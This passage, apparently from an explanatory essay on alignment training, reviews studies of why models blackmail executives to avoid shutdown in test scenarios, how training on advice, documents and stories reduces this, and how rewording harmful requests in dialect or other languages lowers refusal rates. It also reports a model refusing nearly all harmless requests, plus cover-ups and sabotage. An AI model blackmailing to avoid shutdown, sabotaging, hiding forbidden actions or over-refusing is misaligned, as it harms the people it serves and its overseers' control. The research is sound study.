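|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of replies | Not stated | 19% |

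The advice conversations improved behavior in tests where the model acted by itself with software tools, even though the conversations involved no autonomous work. This took about one twenty-eighth of the text.

To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a reply to each user, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without the rewriting, training on advice left the rate at 19 percent, barely below where it started (last row of the table). So the change of setting can't account for the improvement by itself, and the replies also had to work through the principles well.

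Kutasov and colleagues print two sample transcripts, one from before the training and one from after. In the first, a model about to blackmail an executive wrote that using the secret "could be considered blackmail", but overrode that norm because the stakes were high. In the second, a model in the same situation listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted its own shutdown. If these samples are typical, they suggest that the training gave the principle more weight as well as helping the model notice it.

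In one variant of the training, the researchers placed a prompt urging the model to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved replies. They report that this reduced misconduct more, presumably because the model practiced keeping to its principles when told to drop them.

### Why training on the test failed the audit

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had trained with the newer methods.

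Kutasov and colleagues think such training reduces the bad behavior without fixing its cause. Every training dilemma gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A model can learn to recognize that setup and decline, without learning a principle that applies elsewhere. A low rate of blackmail then no longer indicates good behavior in general, so the score stops being useful as a warning.

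The advice data and the test presented much the same conflict, although they differed in setting and in who made the choice. The process for generating the data began with a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, and the users in these conversations could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. In Gentner and colleagues' terms, the two kinds of situation shared structure but few surface features, and people usually fail to transfer what they know between such situations.

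### Documents and stories

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution before the models had learned to act as chat assistants. Claude wrote these documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a large set of them, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The constitution and most of the stories contained nothing like the blackmail scenario.

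The stories were meant to change what a model expects an AI to be like. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on text from its original training, which includes a great deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude. One set of about 12,000 stories explained why the characters acted as they did, and many were about undramatic events such as a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

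A model could learn to recite the constitution without using it, so the researchers compared recall with behavior. Versions that correctly answered more factual questions about the constitution also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less. But these versions had generally been trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behavior separately. The models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. To some degree, they had learned the principles as facts about Claude without adopting them as their own.

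The gains persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmless behavior. Adding varied system prompts and tools to that training also helped, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to combine these methods, did not misbehave at all in the original test. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, so the result isn't due to these methods alone.

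### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic team gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

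The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training can carry over to some situations that differ from it, though one of their own attempts at such training failed to. Lindsey describes what usually happens. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but it draws on later models and on incidents that nobody had designed as tests.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report contrary evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems were already understood well enough to have public benchmarks, so the training had a clear target. Anthropic adds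 that the audits are only a proxy for real misconduct and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive training on other tasks.

A developer can't tell in advance which kind of training it has, so it has to test the model's behavior in situations unlike the training examples. Reading the model's reasoning may become less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model doesn't mention a principle, the principle may still have influenced its behavior.

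### Recognizing a principle in different words

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, April 2026) compared four models' behavior with the safety rules they stated for themselves. For each of 45 kinds of harmful request, each model first answered five questions about its policy. In new conversations, Mittal then gave it 450 requests from a public benchmark and 9,000 rewordings of them, in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages. The consistency score is the average share of replies that matched the model's stated rule.

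| Model | Consistency with stated rules | Original requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 94% | 75% |

Besides having a principle, a model evidently must recognize when the principle applies, as in a request for song lyrics that begins "Yo, drop them lyrics".

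The low consistency scores are harder to interpret because many of the requests are mild. One is for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, and writing it counts as a violation if the model had said it would refuse religious proselytizing. Another is for a lease for a house in New Jersey. All four models said they would refuse every request about poisoning animals, but the examples used to test this rule include a request for a list of ten endangered fish and how to catch them, which may be objectionable but doesn't involve poison. Persuading people to feed lilies to cats is a real violation, since lilies are toxic to cats.

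It is also doubtful that the models had all of these rules. An experimenter can point to an instruction in the context, but the only evidence for a rule here is the model's answer to a questionnaire, and Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have pushed models toward absolute commitments. A model that says it will refuse all religious advocacy and then writes the post about Hinduism has probably described itself inaccurately, and its behavior may be fine.

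These objections weaken the evidence for the effect of rewording less. A mild request is just as mild in dialect, so mildness can't explain why GPT-4.1's refusals fell by 44 points. The scoring could explain part of the drop. A program counted a substantial reply as compliance unless it contained one of 48 phrases, such as "I cannot". If those phrases were all in English, the program would have missed refusals in Chinese.

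o4-mini's results do not clearly show that reasoning helps a model recognize its principles in new wording. The model also refused every prompt in another benchmark, which consists of harmless requests that sound toxic, so it may have kept its promises to refuse because it refuses almost everything. The provider's content filter also blocked some requests before o4-mini could answer, and Mittal counted those as refusals.

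### What the methods share with human learning

Some of these methods resemble the remedies for inert knowledge in people. Adams and colleagues gave students puzzle-like sentences that paired a fact with a situation that called for it. Deliberative alignment and the advice conversations do much the same, since each example begins with a situation and then gives the principle that applies to it, whereas a bare statement of the policy would leave out the situation.

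The resemblance to case comparison is looser. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining statements of principle with many different cases, much as a stated principle helped Gick and Holyoak's participants when they also had two stories. However, the models were trained on cases one at a time, whereas people learn more from comparing cases side by side. Researchers could test whether comparison also helps models by training one model on examples that each advise two users with different problems and explain what the problems have in common, and another on the same advice in separate conversations. If comparison helps, the first model should do better in the audits.

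A travel company can't retrain its assistant, but it can put contrasting cases next to the tax rule in the system prompt, such as a rate in a hotel listing and a price a customer pastes from an email. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to test this before relying on it. They added worked examples of typical mistakes to the prompt, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with simple rules from 79.5 to 87.4 percent but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 77.3 to 44.5 percent. On complex instructions, the same technique raised the Llama model's score by 6.6 points. Examples add their own wording and constraints to the context, and a weaker model may follow those instead of the rule.
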